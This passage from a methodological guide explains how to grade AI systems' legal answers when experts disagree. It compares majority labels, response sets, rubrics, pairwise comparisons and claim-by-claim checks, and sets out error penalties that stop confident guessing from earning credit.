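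The majority label counts 80 answers as good. By that label, the generalists made no mistakes and the employment lawyer wrongly failed 30 good answers. Because the generalists appear never to pass a bad answer, step 3 gives those 30 answers, which are actually bad, a 100 percent chance of being good, and further rounds change nothing. The estimates fit the grades perfectly but rank the lawyer, the only accurate grader, last.

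An evaluator can avoid this by estimating the error rates from answers with known errors, including some that rely on superseded law. If she has enough answers, she should estimate the rates separately for each field, because an employment lawyer may grade answers about wages more accurately than answers about product labels. Some surveys also try to identify a knowledgeable minority by asking people to predict each other's answers.

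### Keeping every grade

A majority label treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous grade, and this can change which system wins. Suppose that on the company's 28 contested and undecided questions, System A gets two passes out of three on 20 answers and none on the other eight. System B gets three passes on 16 answers and one on the other 12. A wins by 20 to 16 if answers are scored by majority label. But A received 40 of 84 possible passes, or 48 percent, while B received 60, or 71 percent.

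Disagreements about different labels in the same data set may need different treatment. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, drew a test set of 110 cases from a collection of 489 US Supreme Court cases, each with an opinion of the Court and one dissent. Three law-trained annotators recorded whether each of the 220 opinions answered the main question in its case with yes or no, and a law professor resolved their disagreements. A careful reader can tell which answer an opinion gives, so it is reasonable to have an expert settle disagreements about this label.

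The annotators also answered 14 questions about each opinion's legal philosophy, such as whether it follows a law's text or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". These judgments are partly subjective, so Zheng and colleagues kept all 9,240 labels. Two annotators gave the same label 69 percent of the time, and kappa was 0.47.

Zheng and colleagues needed a single label for each opinion in some analyses. When they used a majority rule, they recorded a three-way split as "hard to say". They also used a stricter rule, which keeps a label only if all three annotators agree. Under that rule, two votes for text and one for purpose also become "hard to say", even though no annotator chose that label. Someone who sees only the combined label cannot tell whether the opinion had no clear tendency or three confident annotators disagreed about it.

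Ten language models answered the same 14 questions. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three had differed. An evaluator might therefore use a model's "hard to say" answers to decide where to collect more expert grades.

With three options, the annotators can all differ only if one of them chose "hard to say", so part of the pattern may simply reflect opinions that contain little evidence for either side. The result is an average over many labels, and does not establish that a model's doubt is a reliable signal on any one question. Two of the three annotators had graduated from the same undergraduate program, so some of their agreement may come from shared training.

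### A minority reading that 26 LLM judges missed

When experts disagree about an answer, LLM judges that have to give a score may not reflect the disagreement at all. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, tested this with a mock Thai bar exam. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnership and company law, along with reference answers. Forty-two law students and practitioners and eight language models answered them, and the examiners did not know that any of the answers came from a model. All three examiners independently scored the same 15 answers, which came from five participants, including one model. Then 26 LLM judges scored those 15 answers using the same questions, grading regulation and reference answers.

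The official regulation sets a score from 0 to 10 based on how correct the conclusion is and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, and 7 or 8 if it is good. The regulation does not specify how to classify reasoning that leaves out a decisive provision.

This gap mattered for three answers to a question about a director's authority to bind a company. All three reached the right conclusion but did not mention section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the good-faith exception that decides the question.

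| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable. Examiners B and C thought the candidates had covered the substance of the exception without naming it. A was not unusually harsh on the other 12 answers, averaging 5.50 compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C.

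The examiners' alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers. It was −0.34 on the five answers to this question and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two, where the regulation is explicit. Based on the published scores, the three answers in the table account for about 72 percent of the examiners' total squared disagreement.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each LLM judge by its average score on those three answers. Twenty-two of the 26 averaged at least 5, which counted as near the majority reading, and three fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced A's reading. The 22 included large and small models from many companies, and skill at the exam made no obvious difference. Claude 4.6 Opus had scored 20 of 30 points when it took the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast only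 8, yet both graded near the majority.

"Near the majority" overstates the result, since only 16 of the 26 judges averaged between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's scores. The researchers studied the three judges in the table most closely. These three mostly classed the reasoning as acceptable, a middle position that no examiner took on the first two answers. All nine of their explanations mentioned section 1023/1, so they had not missed the omission.

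Choosing an LLM judge by its agreement with a panel favors the majority reading. Suppose an evaluator must choose between a judge that copies examiner A and one that copies examiner B. On the three answers, B's copy matches the median of the examiners' scores exactly, while A's copy is off by an average of 5.3 points. If she uses the mean, which lies between the two readings, B's copy is still closer, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.7 for A's. She will discard A's copy even though a qualified examiner grades that way and the regulation permits A's reading.

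A panel of several such judges will then look very reliable. The three judges in the table agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.77, about twice the examiners' figure. Some of that agreement came from their shared reference answer, since alpha fell to 0.47 when the researchers withheld it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not choose the 26 judges by agreement, so selection cannot explain why the judges converged. The evidence that they converged is also weak. It comes from one examiner's view of one missing citation in three answers, and the 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

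Three examiners are also too few to establish how common A's reading is. If a third of Thai examiners shared it, and each LLM judge were like an examiner picked at random, the chance that all 26 would miss it is about one in 38,000. If only one examiner in twenty shared it, the chance is about one in four. LLM judges trained on similar text are not independent, which makes a unanimous miss more likely. The study is good evidence that a large and varied panel of LLM judges can miss a defensible reading, but it does not show how often this happens.

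The researchers held no calibration meeting before the grading because one might have removed the disagreement they wanted to study. An evaluator who writes her own rubric can avoid this disagreement over missing citations by deciding beforehand how many points to deduct for one.

### Asking which grades are reasonable

Examiners A and B each had to pick a single grade. Nobody asked A whether a 6 would also have been reasonable, or B whether a 2 would. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this format forced choice. They propose collecting a response set instead, meaning every grade that the grader considers reasonable.

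They set out a model of the difference in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). A grader first forms a stable view of which grades are reasonable. She may make a slip when she reports it. If the form accepts only one grade, she then picks one from her set, perhaps by a habit such as failing an answer whenever she is in doubt. In symbols,

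O = F × E × θ

where θ is the distribution of response sets among careful graders, E contains the rates at which they make slips, F contains the rates at which they pick each grade from a set, and O is the distribution of grades that the evaluator sees.

When graders must choose either pass or fail, very different opinions can produce the same split. Suppose 100 lawyers grade the answer that "prompt" notice of a shift change means 24 hours, and 70 pass it. Those 70 might consider only a pass reasonable, and the other 30 only a fail. The same split could also arise if 40 consider only a pass reasonable, 60 would accept either grade, and half of those 60 happen to choose a pass. In the first case 30 lawyers reject the answer, but in the second none do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if graders never select a grade by mistake, an evaluator cannot infer from forced choices which grades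 they consider reasonable unless the form has an option for every possible set of grades, including "either grade is reasonable".

Forcing graders to choose pass or fail is most misleading when people and LLM judges treat doubtful answers differently. Suppose either grade is reasonable for 40 of 100 answers, and the attorneys fail all 40. One LLM judge assesses all 100 answers the same way but passes the doubtful ones, so it matches the attorneys' grades only on the 60 clear answers. A second judge also fails the doubtful answers but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong, so it matches on 80. An evaluator comparing agreement rates would choose the second judge, even though 20 of its grades were wrong and all of the first judge's were reasonable.

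In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges that Guerdan and colleagues selected using forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those they selected using response sets. An earlier version of their paper reported 34 percent, based on five judges and one task, rating the toxicity of online comments. That data set contained no response sets, so they had to assume how often a grader who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The 31 percent figure is the one to cite because it rests on broader evidence, but it is the worst result, not the average. None of the data came from legal tasks, so the size of the loss in legal grading is unknown.

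The remedy is still worth adopting because it takes little effort. The company's grading form can offer "pass", "fail" and "either is reasonable". In simulations for the earlier version, one rating per item with the third option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

Response sets also let the evaluator accept more than one grade. She sets a threshold, say 30 percent, and accepts any grade that at least that share of graders included. The threshold is a policy choice, and acceptance still depends on how many graders support a grade. With ten graders, a 30 percent threshold would exclude a view held by only two, even if those two had the best argument.

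### The German rule on defensible answers

Under German examination law, whether an answer is defensible depends on the argument for it, not on how many supporters it has. Exams that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, so courts fully review whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer as wrong. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. This rule doesn't guarantee a particular mark, so a defensible solution with a weak argument can earn fewer points than one with a strong argument.

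A good standard for contested and undecided questions is that a grader who fails an answer must write down the authority it contradicts or the step missing from its argument. If she can say only that she prefers another view, the answer passes. An answer that reads "prompt" as 24 hours and one that reads it as 48 can then both pass, and the better-argued one can score higher.

Because the company needs advice it can act on, an answer must still meet two conditions from the sorting of questions. It must follow binding authority and disclose any competing view that would change what the company does. A strong argument for one side of the text-message dispute might pass in an exam, which tests a student's skill, but could fail as advice to a retailer if it omits the other side.

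German examiners are also not allowed to count the same error twice. Suppose an answer wrongly states that the company's marketing texts to the Chicago customer count as telephone calls, then correctly explains the do-not-call duties and the $500 damages that would follow if they did. The grader deducts points for the wrong premise but judges the later steps as if it were true. The grader still deducts points for a new mistake in those steps, such as the wrong amount of damages.

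The rule would not have settled the Thai dispute, because Examiner A accepted the candidates' conclusion and objected to their reasoning, and German law leaves the assessment of reasoning largely to the examiner. Disputes about how much an omission should count need a more precise rubric.

### Choosing a method by type of question

| Type of question | What to do when graders split | Which grade to use | What to publish |
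|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Have each grader recheck the answer against the known authority | The majority label, or a specialist's grade if the split remains | The final grade and the original agreement |
| Obscure | Circulate every authority that a grader found, and have a specialist read all the answers, including those with unanimous grades | The specialist's grade, with the authority that supports it | The final grade, and how many grades the authority changed |
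| Contested | Ask each grader which grades are reasonable, and why | A pass for any defensible answer that respects binding authority and discloses a competing view that matters to the user | All the grades and response sets |
| Undecided | Check for invented authority, then ask which grades are reasonable | A pass for any well-supported answer that makes clear that the question is open | All the grades, and the range of conclusions that passed |

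For the retail company, the row for obscure questions is the most expensive. Two systems each answer 22 questions, and a specialist would need about 15 hours to review the 44 answers at 20 minutes each. The questions cover several fields, so the company will probably need more than one specialist.

If the specialist finds that a disagreement over a supposedly settled question reflects a real legal dispute, the evaluator should relabel the question as contested and regrade both systems' answers. She should do this before adding up the scores, because an evaluator who knows the totals could keep relabeling questions until her preferred system wins.

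## Choosing between rubrics, comparisons and claim-by-claim checks

So far the retail company's attorneys have passed or failed each answer. They could instead score each answer against a rubric, pick the better of the two systems' answers, or split each answer into separate claims and check each one. A grader who does not know the law can make mistakes in all three formats, but at different points.

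### One answer under three formats

Suppose that in March 2026 System A gives the familiar wrong answer to the Ohio overtime question. Its answer contains four claims: the $1,128 minimum, the January 2025 increase, the duties requirement and the section of the Code. System B says only that the minimum is $684 and that the duties must qualify.

To write a rubric, an expert lists the criteria and assigns points to each before anyone grades. An employment lawyer might give three points for $684, two for mentioning that a court set aside the 2024 rule, and one for the duties. System A then gets one point out of six and System B gets four. The grader doesn't need to know the law, because the criteria contain it. But if a generalist had copied the criteria from the printed Code, with three points for $1,128 and two for the increase in January 2025, System A would get six points and System B would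 get one.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads both answers side by side and picks the better one. The evaluator can count wins, or use the Bradley–Terry model to put several systems on one scale. The model gives each system i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C just as often, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing. The model then predicts that A will beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. Comparisons need no preparation, but the grader has to know the law. A generalist may well choose System A's overtime answer for its history and citation. The comparison would still have produced a winner if both systems had answered $1,128.

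In a claim-by-claim check, the grader splits System A's answer into its four claims and looks for support for each. If she has found the Texas ruling, she marks the two claims about the salary as wrong and the other two as right, and notes that the answer omits the ruling. If she has only the printed Code, she marks all four as right.

### JudgmentBench

In *JudgmentBench*, released in May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested rubrics and comparisons on the same legal work. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. In one task, the model drafts counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and in another it looks for provisions of a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Each task came with an expert rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, some of which deduct points for invented or irrelevant material.

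To test which format works better, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience graded the answers. On each task, a lawyer received three answers, one from each level, and either scored them with the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched format for the next task. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

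| Measure | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order (1 is a perfect match) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in which the higher-level answer came out ahead, counting rubric ties as half | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time | 4.73 minutes per answer | 1.92 minutes per pair |

The correlation of 0.908 is much more impressive than the 66.9 percent because it pools the judgments of many lawyers, an average of 17 for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the intended answer 66.9 percent of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93 percent of the time, but a majority of three only about 74 percent. The retail company has three attorneys, so it should expect a result closer to 74 percent on any single question.

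Pooling did little to improve the rubric results. In about three-quarters of cases, answers of different quality levels got the same points on a criterion. When excellent answers were compared with good ones, the excellent answer got more points on a criterion 13.3 percent of the time and fewer 11.1 percent of the time. Because this difference is so small, adding graders would not have helped much.

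Yang and colleagues also ran eight LLM judges on the same material. All eight recovered the intended order better through comparisons than through rubrics.

### Longer answers and artificial levels

The lawyers may have been responding partly to length. In 99.3 percent of the original comparisons, the higher-level answer was longer. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as they had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, and the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

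If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half of that drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent answers had originally beaten chance by 20.3 points, so length accounts for about 66 percent of their advantage, leaving 7.0 points for everything else. That remaining share, about 34 percent, is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 57 percent. Longer legal answers can also be better, and rewriting may have added useful analysis, but a lawyer who spends two minutes on a pair can see at once which answer is longer and has no time to look up the citations.

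The quality levels were also artificial, because the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real memo can be deep but imprecise. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience favored the answer intended to be better in only 55.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 74.3 percent for lawyers with four to seven years. The most senior lawyers may have been worse at the task, or they may have seen little difference in substance between the levels.

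Nagl objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the 0.150 may reflect these particular rubrics rather than rubrics in general. He adds that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at recording those differences. For each task, one model wrote all the *JudgmentBench* answers after reading the same documents, which may explain why so many criteria ended in ties.

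The most important limitation for an evaluator without an answer key is that none of the six qualities is legal accuracy. The study shows that lawyers can often tell which of the model's answers was meant to be more thorough and clear, but not that they would prefer a short answer of $684 to a thorough one of $1,128.

### Rubrics in law exams

Exam scripts differ more in substance than the *JudgmentBench* answers, and rubrics have done better on them. In the German public-law mock exam mentioned earlier, graders with a point scheme disagreed much less than those without one.

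In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) reused 16 scripts from that exam and 71 take-home scripts on criminal law. They had 27 language models grade the scripts on the 18-point scale, with and without a sample solution and a point scheme. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the human grades when it had both. According to Nagl, the scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

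Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Machines*, ran a similar test with 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals. GPT-5's grades followed the professors' more closely when it had a detailed rubric. Nagl reports that the grades came no closer when the model scored each rubric element separately or used the rubric to compare scripts in pairs. When the researchers reviewed the largest differences, they found mistakes by both the professors and the model.

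| Test | Measure | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mock exam, human graders | Gap between graders' marks | 5.25 points | 2.94 points |
| *GradeLegal*, public law, GPT-5 | Quadratic weighted kappa with the instructor | 0.58 | 0.91, with a sample solution as well |
| *GradeLegal*, criminal law, GPT-5 | Quadratic weighted kappa with research assistants | 0.31 | 0.60, with a sample solution as well |
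| US finals, GPT-5 | Correlation with the professor | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

The 0.91 comes from only 16 scripts on one case. The criminal-law scripts were more than four times as long, which makes them harder to grade. A legal expert also wrote the criminal-law scheme for the study after the assistants had finished grading, so the model and the assistants graded to somewhat different standards. The 0.60 may therefore understate how well a shared rubric can work.

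In the public-law exam and the US finals, the person who set the grades also wrote the rubric. A model that follows the rubric will agree with that person whether or not the rubric is right. These studies are good evidence that a rubric makes grades more consistent, but any mistakes in the rubric will carry over into the grades.

### Rubrics built from court judgments

Courts write down the issues they decide, so their judgments are an easy source of rubrics. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 24,406 Korean judgments into trees of issues. In one case, a family claims on an accident insurance policy after a death. The top issue in its tree is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external. The last of these depends on whether the person choked or died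 of an existing illness.

The model reads the facts and predicts the court's order, and graders score its answer with a rubric built as a tree of legal issues. A correct order earns 5 of the 10 points. The issues below the top one share the other 5, with 2 for mentioning them and 3 for reaching the same conclusions as the court. Two groups of licensed lawyers used these rubrics on 44 problems, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. The GPT and Gemini judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. The researchers found that LLM judges tended to be more lenient because they accepted legal concepts that were only similar to the correct ones. Ten LLM judges also agreed with each other more when they used issue trees than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10, even though they had the court's full judgment when they gave that score.

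The lawyers' agreement is high, but half of the score depends on whether the predicted order matches the court's, and graders have little room to disagree about that. This weighting also rewards guessing. If a case has four issues below the top one, an answer that mentions all four, gets three right and predicts the wrong order earns 4.25 points (2 + 2.25), while an answer that names the right order and gives no reasons earns 5. An evaluator who borrows the method for contested questions should reduce the points for matching the court's order and let graders credit a sound argument that the court never considered.

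### Checking an answer claim by claim

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, based their method on interviews with four lawyers, who described checking a colleague's work piece by piece. A language model reads a contract, a question and an answer, and splits the answer into separate claims. It tags each claim as correct, incorrect, or correct but irrelevant, and adds a claim tagged "missing" for each important omission. The scores are

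correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
recall = correct / (correct + missing)

and the relevance score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

System A's overtime answer makes two correct claims, two incorrect ones and no irrelevant ones, and it omits one claim. Its correctness is 0.50, its precision 1.00 and its recall 0.67, which gives a relevance score of 0.80. The relevance score is fairly high even though the answer gets the salary wrong, because incorrect claims do not count towards relevance. The correctness score gives the salary no more weight than the section number. An evaluator who uses this method should mark the central claim in advance and fail any answer that gets it wrong.

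Enguehard and colleagues tested whether the method helps people agree by having legal experts review 150 answers about contracts, once on a five-point scale and once claim by claim, with the claims already separated. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88. Their published figures imply that the reviewers agreed on 132 answers instead of 115. Agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54.

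Splitting an answer into claims doesn't show which ones the client needs to know. In an example from the LeMAJ paper, a customer asks about payment terms, and the answer mentions that the order form may set different ones. LeMAJ tagged this claim as irrelevant, but a customer whose order form does so would probably want to know.

The improvement on correctness is also hard to interpret, because the figures are not corrected for chance and the researchers note that usually more than 90 percent of their answers were fully correct. Two reviewers who each passed 90 percent of answers at random would agree 82 percent of the time. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that reviewers became better at spotting errors.

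It also had a contract that settled most claims, whereas a regulatory answer may rest on a statute, two rulings and an agency notice, which the grader first has to find. Claim-by-claim checking at least shows her what to look for and leaves a record that a specialist can correct one claim at a time.

### What experts' preferences show without a key

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large test of preferences on questions that often have no single right answer. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools, who all teach from the same casebook, supplied questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them. Some were about what a case held, while others were hypotheticals or policy questions. The professors wrote answers, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google system that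 had access to the casebook.

The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student without knowing who had written which. They chose the AI answer 75.33 percent of the time, and every professor preferred the AI answers overall. The best professor's answers won about half of their comparisons with the two AI systems, and the weakest professor's won about 3 percent. The professors also flagged 3.53 percent of the AI answers and 12.06 percent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to a student's learning.

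These preferences deserve more weight than a generalist's, because the professors teach the subject and would probably notice a misstated doctrine. But an answer can win a comparison just because the other one is worse. The harm flags are closer to what the retail company needs, since they apply to each answer on its own. The flags also show that AI answers were sometimes unsuitable, even though AI answers usually won the comparisons.

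Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than a general preference for AI answers would explain. The evidence for this is strongest on policy questions. Gemini won about 76 percent of its comparisons with professors. If each professor had picked it at random at that rate, two of them would have agreed about 63 percent of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Observed agreement averaged about 77 percent on policy questions, but only about 65 percent on hypotheticals and questions of doctrine. The researchers calculate a separate baseline for each question and consider the difference between observed and chance agreement substantial, but by this rougher calculation it is small outside policy.

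Professors could also prefer the same style of writing. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, but of the seven text features they measured, only length was associated with a significantly higher win rate. The seven features, none of which measured whether an answer got the law right, together predicted fewer AI wins than the systems achieved, which suggests that content mattered too.

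An evaluator can make preferences more informative by including some pairs where one answer contains a known legal error. If the company's attorneys choose the sound answer in 19 of 20 such pairs, their other choices become more credible, but if they choose it in only 11, their preferences are weak evidence of which answers are legally sound.

### Writing a rubric for a question with several good answers

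Suppose the state statute on shift changes also requires employers to pay four hours' wages to each employee who does not get "prompt" notice. A shop gave 12 hours' notice to three employees who each earn $20 an hour. It asks what it owes, and how much is at stake if a court disagrees. No court has decided whether 12 hours' notice is prompt. This rubric would suit the question.

| Criterion | Points |
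|---|---|
| States that no court or agency has decided how much notice is "prompt" | 2 |
| Supports its reading with the statute's wording or purpose, or with comparable law | 3 |
| Gives an argument for a different reading | 2 |
| Gives four hours' wages per employee as the amount owed or at stake | 2 |
| Calculates the total correctly from the amount it gave | 1 |

One answer might argue that 12 hours was too late and the shop owes $240, and another that 12 hours was prompt and the shop owes nothing but could owe $240 if a court disagrees. An answer that says only "You owe $240" gets three points, but both of these can get all ten. This follows the German rule that an examiner may not mark a defensible answer as wrong.

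The last criterion avoids penalizing one error twice. If an answer misreads the statute as granting two hours' wages and calculates $120, it loses two points for the misreading but keeps the point for the calculation. A criterion that required "$240" would deduct that point too. If the answer also multiplied wrongly and gave $160, it would lose the calculation point, because that is a separate mistake.

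A conclusion can also make later steps unnecessary. If the shop had asked only what it owes, an answer that found that 12 hours was prompt could properly stop there, after steps worth only seven of the ten points. Scoring it out of ten would penalize a defensible conclusion, but scoring it out of seven would give full marks for less work. Nagl says the examiner needs a rule for such cases. The simplest solution is to write the question so that it also asks for the amount at stake, much as a German examiner can ask for an auxiliary opinion on issues that the main solution does not reach.

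A general instruction to accept alternatives may not be enough. For *BenGER*, Nagl and colleagues gave their LLM judge a scheme that awards about 18 to 20 of 20 points to results "defensibly equivalent" to the reference solution. The judge still disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by other lines of reasoning. It is safer to list the acceptable lines of reasoning and send any answer that uses a new one to a specialist.

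*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives useful rules for wording the criteria. Its experts wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions on Chinese law. Each criterion had to be legally correct, relevant to the question and separate from the others. It also had to test one thing, allow only a yes or no, and make sense without outside material. The last rule matters most when graders don't know the law. They would have to check the Code to apply "Explains the status of the 2024 rule correctly", but not to apply "States that a court set aside the 2024 rule".

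The rubric should also list in advance the errors that automatically fail an answer, since in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* a model with the criteria and the correct analysis still gave high scores to drafts that the examiners had failed. Under all-pass scoring, the evaluator should include only essential criteria, because a good answer can fail for missing a single optional one. If she finds a mistake in the rubric during grading, she should correct it and regrade every answer on the changed criterion.

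Before using a rubric, she should try it on a few answers of different quality. Chen and colleagues scored answers from three models of very different sizes and re-examined any rubric whose scores did not rise with model size. This is a quick way to find vague criteria, but it assumes that the largest model gives the best answer. If a large model had answered the overtime question with $1,128 and full citations, the test would have flagged a rubric that correctly failed that answer. A specialist should therefore read the answers before changing the criteria. Chen and colleagues paid about $154,000 for reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, or $177 each.

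### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether staff can rely on an answer | A rubric by a lawyer who knows the field | A mistake in the rubric affects every grade |
| Choosing between answers that are all legally sound | Comparisons | Graders may reward length |
| Finding the errors in a long answer | A claim-by-claim check | Minor claims count as much as the conclusion |
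| Following one system over time | The same rubric, with an expiry date | The law changes and the rubric does not |

The time that comparisons save over rubrics depends on the number of systems. At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, one attorney needs about 3.2 hours to compare two systems on 100 questions, and 15.8 hours to score all 200 answers with existing rubrics. With six systems, each question has 15 possible pairs, and comparing them all takes about as long as scoring the six answers with rubrics. The evaluator can skip some pairs and use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate their results. None of these times is long enough to check the law, so a grader who has to look up authorities will need much longer.

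A short rubric is usually enough for settled questions. Obscure questions need a rubric from a specialist, or a claim-by-claim check against authorities that a specialist has confirmed are still in force. Comparisons by generalists are least suitable for these questions, because the generalists may all prefer the same outdated answer.

On contested and undecided questions, graders can use a rubric like the one for the shift change to determine whether each answer is acceptable, then compare acceptable answers to determine which gives better advice. The retail company could score all 200 answers first and compare only the pairs in which both systems passed. If there are 50 such pairs, comparing them adds about 1.6 hours per attorney.

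## Why confident wrong answers get credit, and how to score against it

A confident wrong answer can earn credit for two reasons. If abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, a guess can gain points but never lose any. When graders cannot check the law, they have little to judge except the writing, so an assured answer may pass even if it is false. The evaluator can fix the scoring with simple arithmetic, but this does little unless the graders also catch the errors.

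### Why guessing pays

Suppose a system's best answer to one of the retail company's questions has a 20 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, answering earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even an answer with a 1 percent chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam on which students bluff because a blank earns nothing. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

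"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks. Nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with invented facts. Developers tend to keep models that guess because they use such scores to choose between models.

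*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes two real models that resemble Systems A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

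Better research tools reduce guessing but don't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when a search finds nothing clear. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, states that accuracy can never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable. The shift-notice question is unanswerable if the grader expects a number of hours.

### A penalty for each error

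The usual remedy is to take points away for errors, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right is worth on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that fraction is the confidence threshold above which answering pays. Written the other way round, a threshold of t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, 3 gives 75 percent and 9 gives 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.)

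To use new figures for the company's two systems, suppose specialists check every answer and find that System A gets 70 right and 30 wrong, while System B gets 68 right and 7 wrong and abstains on 25. A has higher accuracy, 70 percent to 68. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, A scores 70 − 90, or −20, and B scores 68 − 21, or 47. Even a penalty of 0.1 would put B ahead, because A's two extra right answers come with 23 extra errors.

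The penalty for a wrong answer should be its cost divided by what a right answer saves. If a right answer saves the company $300 in legal fees and a wrong one costs it $900 on average, the penalty is 3. The Ohio overtime error, at $23,088 a year, would carry a penalty of about 77, so a system should give a figure only if it is almost 99 percent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to estimate the harm for each problem and user, and suggest a few round confidence thresholds instead. The evaluator can report results at several of them.

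| Penalty per error | Threshold | System A | System B | A system that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 68 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 61 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 47 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 5 | 0 |

The scoring rule can also determine whether a developer adopts a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, but its average score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to about 14 percent of questions.

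### Missing authority and the cost of caution

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tests whether models abstain when the right legal authority is missing. It adapts CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice set on the holdings of cited cases. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Demir also added a sixth option to every item, for answering that none of the holdings was right.

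When the correct holding was missing from the options, the six generative models still picked a wrong one in 37.8 to 85.6 percent of the items. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1 percent of the items.

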